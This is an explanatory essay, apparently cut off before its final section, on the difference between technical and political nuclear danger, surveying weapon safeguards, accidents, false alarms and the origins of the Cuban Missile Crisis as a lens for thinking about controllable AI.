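# Nuclear crises caused by politics, and what they predict for controllable AI

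## What is the difference between a technical and a political nuclear danger?

A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city. Nine states now have them, but no state has used one in war since the United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945. A technical nuclear danger starts with a fault in a warhead, a sensor or the organisation that looks after the weapons. A political danger starts with what leaders want, what they fear and what they believe about their rivals, and it would exist even if every device and crew performed exactly as planned.

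The remedies differ as well. An engineer can redesign a detonator without a rival government's permission, and the weapon becomes safer even if the two governments are on bad terms. Settling a dispute over territory or missile bases takes at least two governments, and one of them may prefer to keep it going.

### Four things that can go wrong

American efforts to prevent accidental nuclear war have concentrated on four scenarios, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*: unauthorised use, mechanical failure that sets off a weapon, false warning of an attack, and misperception that turns an incident or a crisis into a nuclear exchange. The last category should be broader than misperception, because leaders can read each other correctly and still choose steps that lead to war.

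One technical danger is that a bomber crash, or a fire that reaches a missile, starts a weapon's detonation sequence without an order. Weapon safety is the design and handling that prevent this. An accidental explosion could kill a great many people, but it would not in itself be a war. It would become one if a government mistook it for an attack, which is more likely if that government already expects one.

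Someone without authority can also use a weapon. In the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), an expert committee defines unauthorised nuclear war as one that a subordinate decides to start without direction from the leadership. Use control means the locks, codes and procedures meant to prevent this, such as the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from being armed until someone enters the right code. But if an enemy's first strike kills the leaders or cuts their communications, forces that can fire only on the leaders' orders cannot fire at all. A government can guard against this by authorising commanders in advance to fire. The committee accepts that such delegation may strengthen deterrence, but adds that it raises the risk of an unauthorised war.

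The third possibility is that a warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Satellites and radars watch for missile launches so that leaders can respond before the warheads land. An intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, so leaders have minutes to decide whether the report is true. *How Nuclear War Could Start* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes the example of a faulty computer that wrongly reports incoming missiles, leading a country to retaliate against the supposed attacker. Weapon safety and use control would not prevent this, because the order would be lawful, the codes correct and the warheads in working order.

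Finally, leaders can choose steps that lead to war. They may order a nuclear strike, or a much smaller step, such as a blockade or a cross-border raid, that provokes a larger response. China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 shows how this happens, though China had no nuclear weapons at the time. United Nations forces under American command had driven the North Korean army out of the South and were advancing into the North. China tried to signal that it would intervene, but its signals were too subtle and the US government did not understand them. Chinese troops then crossed into Korea, and the war continued for more than two years. Governments ordered each of these moves, and their armed forces carried them out.

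Real events do not always fit neatly under one of these descriptions, and failures of organisation are the hardest to classify. A captain who fires against orders has defeated use control. But if he fires under a standing instruction that the leaders approved months earlier and have since forgotten, he has obeyed orders, and the fault is partly administrative and partly political. Politics and machinery also affect each other. When leaders raise the alert level to impress a rival, crews load and move more weapons in a greater hurry, which makes accidents more likely. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats this as an interaction between routes to nuclear use, in which crisis conditions can contribute to an accident.

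A workable test is to ask how much of the danger would have remained if every device, sensor and crew had performed as intended. Usually, only part of it would have.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

A second set of terms sorts nuclear use by what leaders intended.

- Deliberate use is use that a leader chooses and orders. Example: the American bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, which President Harry Truman had approved.
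- Inadvertent use grows out of steps that neither side's leaders meant to end in nuclear war. Example, a scenario that strategists discussed in the 1980s: NATO, the American-led military alliance, sinks Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war in Europe, and Moscow, watching its means of retaliation disappear, fires what it has left.
- Accidental or unauthorised use comes from a malfunction, or from someone without authority to order it. Example: a submarine captain who has lost contact with his capital fires a nuclear torpedo on his own decision.

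The first two overlap. In the submarine scenario, someone in Moscow does eventually give an order. "Inadvertent" describes the path to that order, which begins with a naval operation that NATO's leaders consider ordinary.

CNAS (2024) observes that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That is good evidence against the idea that wars start by themselves, and a reason to examine leaders' decisions closely. It is much weaker evidence that leaders get the wars they intended. Beijing fully authorised China's intervention in Korea, but the intervention followed from an advance that Washington had authorised without expecting that response.

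"Accident" is an equally loose word. The 2025 CNAS list of ways a nuclear war might start by accident includes officers loading weapons onto the wrong vehicle, which is a handling error. It also includes suspicious activity around nuclear bases turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear one, which can happen without any equipment failing, because one side misreads the other.

Wan objects to the usual division between deliberate and inadvertent use because a launch in response to a false alarm is both. The leader means to fire, but would not have done so with accurate information. He proposes four categories instead: doctrinal use, which follows a state's declared policy; escalatory use, which grows out of an existing crisis or conflict; unauthorised use; and accidental use. The National Academies committee has a longer list. The schemes compare as follows.

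| What goes wrong | Kind of use | Wan | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warhead explodes by accident | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental |
| Someone without authority uses a weapon | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
| A warning system reports an attack that is not happening | Deliberate order, false information | Accidental | Misinformed |
| Leaders choose steps that lead to war | Deliberate or inadvertent | Doctrinal or escalatory | Mainly escalatory, pre-emptive or preventive |

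The schemes disagree about how to classify one danger, false warning. Its cause is technical, but the decision to believe the warning is at least partly political, because a report of incoming missiles is easier to doubt in a quiet month than in a week when war already seems close.

### Deterrence, first strikes and second strikes

Governments maintain some nuclear danger on purpose. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by convincing it that acting would leave it worse off. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of punishment, which works only if the rival believes that a leader might carry it out. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence therefore has to keep open the option of deliberately using nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have published at least an outline of when they would consider doing so.

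These policies vary widely. When Wan surveyed them in 2019, China and India had declared that they would not use nuclear weapons first, though India had kept the option of a nuclear reply to a major biological or chemical attack. Russia's 2014 doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that put the existence of the state in jeopardy. The United States referred to "extreme circumstances" and left some of them undefined. Such vagueness can help deterrence, because a rival who does not know the threshold for nuclear use may stay well below it. It can also lead a rival to cross the threshold unknowingly. The National Academies committee describes the threat of escalation to nuclear war as both a tool of crisis management and a risk. Engineers cannot remove that risk as they would a technical defect, because governments want the threat that produces it.

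A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can launch them. First use is broader and means being the first side to fire any nuclear weapon, even a single small warhead on a battlefield. A state has a second-strike capability if it could absorb a first strike and still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Suppose a state owns 200 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy all but ten. If the attacker would regard the loss of ten cities as unbearable, the state still has a second-strike capability, and the attack makes no sense. Now suppose the attack would destroy 199 and the attacker expects to shoot down the last one. In a crisis, both governments then have a reason to hurry. The stronger may want to strike while it can win, and the weaker may want to fire before it loses its weapons, a pressure that strategists call "use them or lose them".

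How many warheads would survive an attack is largely a technical question, and governments put missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. The number needed to deter an attack depends on what the attacking leader is willing to lose, which can't be determined by counting missiles.

In the National Academies classification, a pre-emptive war begins when one side strikes because it fears the other is about to, or because it sees a large advantage in going first. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. If both sides have a secure second-strike capability, neither has much reason to pre-empt, since striking first would not save it from retaliation. But their political dispute remains, and they may still be tempted to pursue it by means short of nuclear war.

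### What counts as a nuclear crisis

Scholars usually take their definition of an international crisis from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project, a long-running academic database. The project's *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* sets two conditions. First, hostile dealings between two or more adversaries must change in kind and grow more intense, with a high probability of military hostilities (or, if a war is already under way, the military balance must shift for the worse). Second, the events must challenge the existing structure of the international system, globally or in one region. The project's *Version 16* lists 512 such crises between 1918 and 2021. Researchers who study nuclear crises usually start from the first condition and add that the states on both sides have nuclear weapons, so a nuclear crisis is a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states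 in which the chance of fighting rises sharply. A crisis can meet this definition without any equipment malfunctioning.

Three episodes supply most of the evidence in what follows.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade to force their removal. The dispute was over those missiles, the American missiles in Turkey that Moscow wanted gone, and whether Fidel Castro's government would survive a possible American invasion.

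In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a headquarters exercise in which staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence was then looking for signs of a surprise Western attack. The danger was that Soviet leaders would mistake the rehearsal for preparation for a real attack and strike first.

In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides the disputed region of Kashmir and seized positions near the Indian-held town of Kargil. The two countries were fighting over those positions and over control of Kashmir more broadly. India also had to decide whether to carry the fighting into Pakistani-held territory and risk a nuclear response.

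Cuba and Kargil meet the definition easily. Able Archer is harder to classify, because NATO's governments did not think they were in a crisis that week. The ICB Project has a category, the one-sided crisis, for cases in which one state believes it is in a crisis because of something an adversary has said or done, but the adversary does not believe it is in one. Researchers found 109 of these between 1918 and 1994. Whether Able Archer belongs among them depends on what Soviet leaders believed. Viktor Yesin, then serving in the Soviet rocket forces, recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive (2018) that his forces and others went on "combat alert", though he never came close to launching. The historian Simon Miles is sceptical, and in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* he counts the episode among the myths of the late Cold War.

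### The question for AI

Engineers and officers can reduce, but not eliminate, the danger from faulty warheads, disobedient or confused subordinates, and false warnings. The National Academies committee notes a common view that complex systems produce unforeseeable accidents, but it also notes that good checks and well-designed redundancy can make some complex systems safer than simple ones. If those dangers can shrink while the danger from leaders' own choices remains, should we expect the same of artificial intelligence?

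To isolate the political danger, it helps to assume that the technical problem has been solved. Controllable AI means advanced AI that reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, whatever they intend. This condition is hypothetical and narrow. Those people may be peaceful or aggressive, well informed or badly mistaken, and a rival government may be unable to tell which. Similarly, a coded lock on a warhead works the same way whether or not the order is wise. AI that obeys its owners also does not guarantee that they can control a crisis, because they do not control what the other side does.

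The condition does not hold in December 2026. Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's report on how these systems are becoming harder to monitor.

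## Had safe handling of nuclear weapons been mastered by the time of these crises?

Nuclear states had only partly mastered safe handling, and the gaps were different in 1962, 1983 and 1999. This affects the comparison with controllable AI, because a crisis that also involved unreliable equipment is not enough to establish how much danger politics alone would create.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must explode whenever a lawful order arrives and never at any other time. Specialists call this the always/never problem. The two demands conflict, because every safeguard is one more part that can break. A safety switch may prevent an accident in peacetime, but if it jams in the "off" position in one warhead out of a hundred, that warhead will be a dud in a war.

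The armed services had to guarantee that the weapons would always work when ordered, and they often resisted new safeguards. In the late 1950s the US Army objected that an extra switch would make missile warheads less reliable, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident* by Jason Weaver. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming, firing and safety parts of American nuclear weapons.

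Crews kept the nuclear core of early American bombs separate and inserted it shortly before use, so a crash could set off a bomb's conventional explosive but not cause a nuclear explosion. By the late 1950s commanders feared that a surprise attack would leave no time for assembly, and the United States adopted "sealed-pit" weapons, which have the nuclear material permanently inside. Safety then depended on switches and the design of the warhead.

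In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wrote that four separate controls made an accidental explosion a "negligible factor", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Sandia's engineers were less confident. In 1959 they described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and warned that a government might mistake an accident for the start of a war. Weaver cites an early study that found that if crews loaded the weapons onto aircraft, an accidental explosion in any decade had a one in five chance for a hydrogen bomb and was nearly certain for an atomic bomb.

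### How the safeguards work

In most nuclear weapons, a shell of conventional explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium. To cause a nuclear explosion, the shell has to detonate on all sides at almost the same instant, so that it squeezes the core evenly. A crash or a fire usually sets off the explosive at a single point. In a one-point-safe weapon, the resulting uneven squeeze produces almost no nuclear yield.

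By 1963 American requirements limited the nuclear yield from an accidental explosion to the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The official history by William Stevens, who worked on weapons at Sandia for some three decades, describes a loophole (Stevens (2001), *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*). If the explosion started at one particular place on the explosive, the chance of a nuclear yield was about one in 1,000. Designers accepted this because the chance of an explosion starting at exactly that place was also perhaps one in 1,000, for a combined chance of one in a million. In April 1968 the Defense Department ruled this reasoning out and required the chance of a nuclear yield to be no more than one in a million wherever the explosion started.

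An environmental sensing device is a switch that closes only under the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile or the air pressure at a certain height. A handling error in a warehouse should not arm a warhead, because the warhead has not been launched. Sandia proposed these devices for missile warheads in 1958 and retrofitted weapons with them between 1959 and 1961. They are less useful in bombs, because a bomb that drops out of a disintegrating aircraft falls in much the same way as one released over a target.

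Permissive action links are coded locks meant to stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorization. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops among the people they should stop, but the original worry was America's allies. The United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one" (quoted by the National Security Archive). The first lock was an electromechanical switch, and engineers worried that its noise would give away the code. According to Stevens, government codebreakers spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype and failed. John Kane, an engineer at Sandia, then found a way to do it, and Sandia began assigning staff to attack its own designs.

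The most important advance came after 1968. That year Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, set limits that American designers still follow. Before it receives the signal to arm, a weapon may have no more than one chance in a billion of exploding through a component failure during its lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in any single accident. Sandia's engineers then burned and crushed existing hardware and found that melting circuit boards sometimes connected wires that were supposed to stay apart. They had expected fire to break the circuits.

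Their new design encloses the detonators and firing circuits in a barrier that keeps electricity out. Current can pass through only at a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that the Nuclear Weapon Archive compares to a drawbridge over a moat. The switch lets current through only after it receives a set pattern of pulses, often 24 of them. Stray current is very unlikely to imitate this pattern, and most types of strong link lock after one wrong pattern. No barrier survives every fire, so the designers also put a weak link inside, such as a capacitor that melts before the barrier does. The detonators cannot fire without the capacitor.

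### Four accidents

*The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) reports 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion. This is limited evidence of safety, because 32 accidents without an explosion are statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 9 per cent per accident, and in many of the early ones the bomb had no core in it.

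The closest call was probably at Goldsboro, North Carolina. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that the crew would normally have pulled from the cockpit. One bomb went through most of its arming sequence on the way down. Its generator supplied power, its pressure switches closed, its parachute opened and its timer ran. When it hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal. The bomb did not explode because one switch, which the crew controlled, was still set to "safe".

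That switch was not very dependable. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal Sandia film that mentions about 30 incidents in which such switches had operated inadvertently. In 1962, ground crews at an overseas base found four bombs with their switches set to armed. Stevens describes a seven-month investigation that traced the cause to a loose nut in the aircraft, which had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line.

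The second Goldsboro bomb was further from exploding, because its parachute did not open and its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned its safety switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts. Three years earlier, the Joint Chiefs had been reassured by having four controls. But two safeguards that each fail in one accident out of 1,000 will both fail in only one out of a million if no single event can defeat both, and the Goldsboro crash defeated three.

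On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares, in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium, and American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. A third bomb came down on land, and the navy recovered the fourth from the sea in April. There was no nuclear explosion because the conventional explosive did not go off evenly. One-point safety is meant to prevent a nuclear explosion in this situation, but two such impacts are too few to show whether the risk was one in a million or one in a thousand.

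Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed near the American air base at Thule, in Greenland. The crash and fire destroyed its four hydrogen bombs and contaminated the ice. Again, there was no nuclear explosion, which would have required an even detonation. The next day the United States permanently ended the flights that had kept armed bombers in the air around the clock.

A repairman at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket into the silo of a Titan II missile on 19 September 1980, puncturing a fuel tank. About eight hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one man and throwing the missile about 1,000 feet. Recovery teams found the warhead intact. No one had begun a launch, so the warhead had not received its normal arming signals, and the blast did not reproduce them. The warhead was the missile version of the B53 bomb, one of four weapons that Sandia's engineers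 had listed for urgent review in the 1970s.

### False warnings

None of these safeguards helps against a false warning. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a live computer. Kimball (2019) recounts that American bomber and missile forces went on alert and the flying emergency command post took off. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says the alert ended when officers checked the radars and launch-detection satellites, which showed no attack.

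*How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) attributes the false warning of 3 June 1980 to a faulty computer chip, in contrast to the human and system errors of 1979. A news report archived by News Sniffer put the chip's price at 46 cents. Displays in different command centres showed different numbers of missiles at different times, which was a clue that the warning was false. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but the sensors again showed no attack. The fault recurred three days later.

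Even well-known details of these events are uncertain. In the most famous story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, gets a call in the middle of the night about an incoming strike. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places the call in November 1979, while Kimball places it in June 1980. Notes by Brzezinski's military assistant, released in 2020, cast doubt on whether the call happened as Brzezinski described it.

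After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memo that misleading indications would occur from time to time, but that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. His assurance had some support, since in both 1979 and 1980 officers compared independent sensors and found the error. But the Union of Concerned Scientists adds that tensions with Moscow were low in 1979, which made people sceptical of the alarm from the start.

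Relations were much worse on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. That night a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He had no authority to launch anything, so Gizmodo overstates his role when it credits him with deciding not to launch a counter-attack. He reported a false alarm before he could be sure. He explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that ground radars had not confirmed the launches and that he did not trust the new system. The usual explanation for the error is sunlight reflecting off high clouds. No one can know whether Petrov's superiors would have recommended a launch if he had reported an attack.

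### Devices or organisations?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that better devices would not be enough to prevent accidents, because organisations themselves cause them. He built on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought serious accidents were bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways no one foresees and too quickly for anyone to step in. Sagan added organisations' internal politics to this explanation. Commanders want readiness as well as safety, officers have careers to protect, and secrecy keeps outsiders from learning about mistakes.

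He was arguing against the "high-reliability" school, scholars who had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that rarely go wrong. They believed an organisation can avoid nearly all serious accidents if its leaders put safety first and it has backups for both people and equipment, trains constantly, lets staff on the spot make decisions, and learns from its errors.

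Backups are the clearest point of disagreement. In 1968 the air force kept a B-52 flying over the missile-warning radar at Thule so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The flights were a safeguard against false warnings, but they also led to a B-52 crashing near Thule. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the station, the radar and its backup would have gone silent at the same time, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

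Documents released since Sagan wrote support much of his case. Sandia's managers unwisely presented sensing devices to the military as "goofproofers", and air force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel (National Security Archive, 2022, citing Stevens's history). In 1974 Sandia warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed repair or retirement, but the response was mostly delay. When its engineers showed defence officials a board of burned components, some were furious. The Pentagon kept loading one of the suspect weapons, a short-range missile, onto bombers on peacetime alert until 1990, when it stopped after pressure from Congress and a newspaper exposé.

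This history also gives some support to the high-reliability school, because Sandia's engineers kept looking for faults and had enough independence to complain, and the weapons did become safer. But it took about 16 years to act on the 1974 warning, and Sagan's theory explains that delay better than the high-reliability school's does. Organisations can also fail when the devices work. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one base to another, where they sat unguarded for hours. Sagan's account of the June 1980 alarms is now incomplete. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that he had no access to documents declassified later.

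### The state of control in 1962, 1983 and 1999

| | Accidental explosion | Unauthorised use | False warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, superpowers | Not mastered | Not mastered | Not mastered |
| 1983, superpowers | Partly mastered | Largely mastered, with gaps | Not mastered |
| 1999, India and Pakistan | Low risk while warheads were stored apart | Dependent on guards and orders | Little warning equipment to fail, or to check a rumour against |

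In June 1962, four months before the Cuban crisis, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). A month earlier, at the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric had said that he expected installation to begin with the Jupiter missiles that summer at the earliest, and that sending more weapons to Europe would not wait for the locks. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme that priority only in March 1963. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials were still putting off a decision on locks for the Minuteman missiles based in the United States.

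During the crisis, Kennedy relied on orders. He wanted the American crews of the Jupiters in Turkey to understand that they must not fire without his personal authorisation, even if the Soviet Union attacked them. When an official assured him that those instructions had already gone out, he asked for new ones anyway, according to the History News Network. Blanton recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also told his commanders in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without direct orders from Moscow. The Soviet tactical warheads there seem to have had no coded locks, though the evidence on Soviet hardware is thin. Warning systems were also new, and in October 1960 the radar at Thule had mistaken the rising moon for a missile attack.

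By 1983 use control was much stronger. The United States had coded locks on its weapons in Europe, and specialists generally describe Soviet central control as strict. The gaps were mostly in forces that had to be ready quickly or operate alone. American missile submarines needed no outside code to launch and relied on several crew members acting together. Stevens formally objected to the army's plans for the Pershing II missile, which reached West Germany in November 1983, because its launch drills ran the countdown to one second before take-off. An army captain solved the problem by adding a coded safety device to the missile's first stage.

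Protection against accidental explosion had advanced less. Weaver reports that only half of American weapons had the strong-link and weak-link design in 1990, more than 20 years after engineers first recommended it. In 1983, therefore, the weapons were fallible as well as the warning systems, although the usual account treats the weapons as under control.

India and Pakistan had much smaller arsenals in 1999, and most specialists believe they normally stored warheads apart from missiles and aircraft. However, Todd Sechser, then a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in Defense News' *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999) that US government sources believed both countries had placed nuclear devices on ballistic missiles. He wrote this in November, almost four months after the Kargil fighting ended, so it does not establish where the warheads were during the fighting.

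Sechser also found that India and Pakistan were unwilling or unable to develop safety devices like the American ones. A Pakistani newspaper reported in April 1999 that the prime minister held final authority over a launch, but Sechser argued that this authority was merely symbolic without coded locks. The army overthrew the prime minister six months later. Pakistan did not announce a formal nuclear command authority until February 2000, and India did not until January 2003.

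Storing warheads apart offers the same protection as the removable cores of early American bombs, because an unassembled weapon cannot explode by accident or be fired by a lone officer. In both cases, the protection lasts only until a government orders its forces to assemble the weapons, which it is most likely to do in a crisis.

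## How did the Cuban Missile Crisis arise, and what nearly turned it into war?

Khrushchev started the Cuban crisis in May 1962, when he decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. He was responding in part to what the United States had already done to Cuba and along the Soviet Union's borders. The missing locks and unreliable warning systems of the time did not start the crisis.

### Why Khrushchev sent the missiles

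Castro's revolutionaries took power in Cuba at the start of 1959 and soon seized American oil companies and other businesses. The United States cut diplomatic relations and imposed sanctions. In April 1961, three months after Kennedy took office, the CIA landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's army defeated it within days. That November Kennedy's government began Operation Mongoose, a covert programme to overthrow or kill Castro. In 1962 American forces practised removing an imaginary Caribbean dictator named Ortsac, which is Castro spelled backwards.

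Historians have not shown that Kennedy had decided to invade, but it was reasonable to fear that he would. Blanton quotes a Mongoose planning paper of July 1962 that included the option of using a provocation and then overthrowing Castro by military force. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1989 that in a Cuban leader's place he might have expected an American invasion.

According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023), a survey of six decades of research, Khrushchev's two strongest motives for sending missiles to Cuba were to defend the island and to reduce the strategic imbalance with the United States. Only a few dozen missiles on Soviet territory could reach the United States, and some of those were not ready to fire. The Soviet Union had more than 500 shorter-range missiles that could hit Europe, and moving a few dozen of these to Cuba would double or triple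 the number of warheads that could reach American cities. Until 1961 Khrushchev had benefited from a widespread American belief that Moscow was ahead in missiles. That ended in October 1961, when US Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric made American superiority public in a speech. Khrushchev's advisers told him that catching up would take years, and putting missiles in Cuba looked faster.

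The American Jupiter missiles in Turkey mattered to Khrushchev more as an insult than as a military threat. There were only 15, and they were vulnerable and already obsolete. But he often complained about them, and described his plan for Cuba as throwing a hedgehog down Uncle Sam's trousers. Kennedy and his advisers at first suspected a fourth motive, that Khrushchev wanted something to trade for a Western withdrawal from Berlin. Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis, and historians have largely dropped the idea.

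*Blundering on the Brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023), a *Foreign Affairs* article that uses newly declassified Soviet documents, explains the crisis mainly by Khrushchev's resentment of American behaviour and his fear of losing Cuba. At a Kremlin meeting on 22 October 1962, according to the minutes, Khrushchev told his colleagues that the whole operation was meant to deter an American attack on the island. He said this after his plan had gone wrong, when protecting an ally was the most respectable explanation he could give.

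Morgan points out a problem with the view that Khrushchev sent the missiles to defend Cuba. Several of Khrushchev's aides and some Cuban officials urged him to announce a defence treaty and a shipment of conventional arms. More than 40,000 Soviet troops on the island might have deterred an invasion without threatening American cities. Khrushchev instead sent ballistic missiles in secret, which made an American attack more likely. Defending Cuba therefore explains why he sent military aid, but his choice of long-range missiles is hard to explain without the strategic balance.

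### What each leader misjudged

Khrushchev expected to keep the missiles secret until they were in place. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, had visited Cuba and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. In July, Major General Igor Statsenko flew over the chosen sites and found that the palms stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered one-sixteenth of the ground. His warning apparently never reached Khrushchev. Radchenko and Zubok write that when a Soviet adviser began to tell Khrushchev that American spy planes would find the missiles, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, kicked the adviser under the table. The Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, twice asked to move some of the sites. Moscow refused both times, in some cases only because the new locations did not match the original directive.

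In *Essence of Decision*, the best-known study of the crisis, Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow instead thought that Soviet crews had failed to hide the missiles because their standard procedures had never required camouflage. The newer documents count against this, because they show that officers in Cuba understood the problem and reported it. *Blundering on the Brink*, the Wilson Center's introduction to the documents, also lists equipment failures in the tropical heat, including blown fuses, corrosion and generator blackouts. These faults delayed the missiles but did not cause the dispute over them. A more competent operation might have been more dangerous, because Kennedy would have discovered the missiles later, when more of them were ready to fire.

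Khrushchev's other mistake was misjudging Kennedy. He reasoned that since he had put up with American missiles in Turkey, Kennedy would put up with Soviet missiles in Cuba. His foreign minister warned him of a political explosion in the United States, and his deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, openly opposed the plan. Khrushchev knew little about the pressure on Kennedy at home, where Republicans were calling his Cuban policy timid and Congress faced elections in November. Khrushchev also deliberately took great risks. He compared his brinkmanship to filling a glass until the water stands slightly above the rim without spilling.

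Kennedy misread Khrushchev as well. On 4 September he warned publicly that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive weapons in Cuba. He meant to deter a shipment, but it was already on its way. Khrushchev learned of the warning on 7 September and responded by adding short-range nuclear warheads for use against an invasion. Morgan argues that the Americans misunderstood Khrushchev because they saw only his bullying and did not recognise his weakness.

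American intelligence made this worse. On 19 September the CIA estimated that putting missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet policy. But the Soviet Union had stationed medium-range missiles in East Germany for six months in 1959. A CIA report had described this in January 1961, but the people who wrote the estimate had apparently not seen it. On the night of 19 September, a CIA informant at the port of Mariel watched crews unload rockets more than 20 metres long. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, recounts that an analyst in Washington dismissed the informant's report, suggesting he had seen anti-aircraft missiles, which are half that length. Meanwhile, senior officials had stopped flights over central Cuba for five weeks because they feared losing a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane.

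The Harvard historian Serhii Plokhy makes such errors the theme of *Nuclear Folly* (2021). In his view, both leaders "marched from one mistake to another", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He blames ideology, political ambition, bad intelligence and cultural misunderstanding, none of which is a fault in a weapon.

### Air strike, invasion or blockade

A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them on the morning of the 16th. For six days he and a group of advisers known as ExComm secretly debated bombing the sites, invading the island and blockading it.

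Kennedy favoured an air strike at first. But a strike would kill Soviet soldiers and leave no time for diplomacy. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, head of the air force's Tactical Air Command, told Kennedy that even a large attack would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles. A single remaining missile could destroy an American city. An invasion would eliminate the rest, but it would mean war with the Soviet troops on the island.

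A blockade had an obvious weakness too, as it would do nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. The sociologist David Gibson analysed the recordings of the ExComm debates and concluded, in Morgan's summary, that no one could show how a blockade alone would make Khrushchev remove them. The advisers reached agreement partly by no longer discussing certain risks, including the risk of having to bomb the missiles later, when they would be operational. The blockade's main advantage was that it gave Khrushchev time to think and left the other options open. Kennedy announced it on television on 22 October.

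Dobbs found that the most famous scene of the crisis, a confrontation at sea two days later, never happened. Secretary of State Dean Rusk is supposed to have said afterward that the other fellow had just blinked, but Khrushchev had turned his missile-carrying ships around more than 24 hours earlier. When Kennedy believed that his navy was about to intercept them, the two sides were more than 500 miles apart.

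Kennedy also did not know how soon the missiles could be used. The first site became operational on 20 October, and all 24 launchers were ready by the evening of the 27th. But the Soviet command had stored the warheads 70, 90 and 300 miles from the three regiments, and bringing them to the launchers would have taken 14 to 24 hours. On 27 October Statsenko moved some of the warheads closer to the most distant regiment, which cut the time it needed to ten hours.

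Storing the warheads apart from the missiles guarded against accidents and unauthorised launches, but it also left the missiles vulnerable to a surprise attack. Radchenko and Zubok argue that if ExComm had known about the resulting delay in launching, the advocates of bombing would have had a stronger case. This precaution could therefore have made war more likely.

### The settlement

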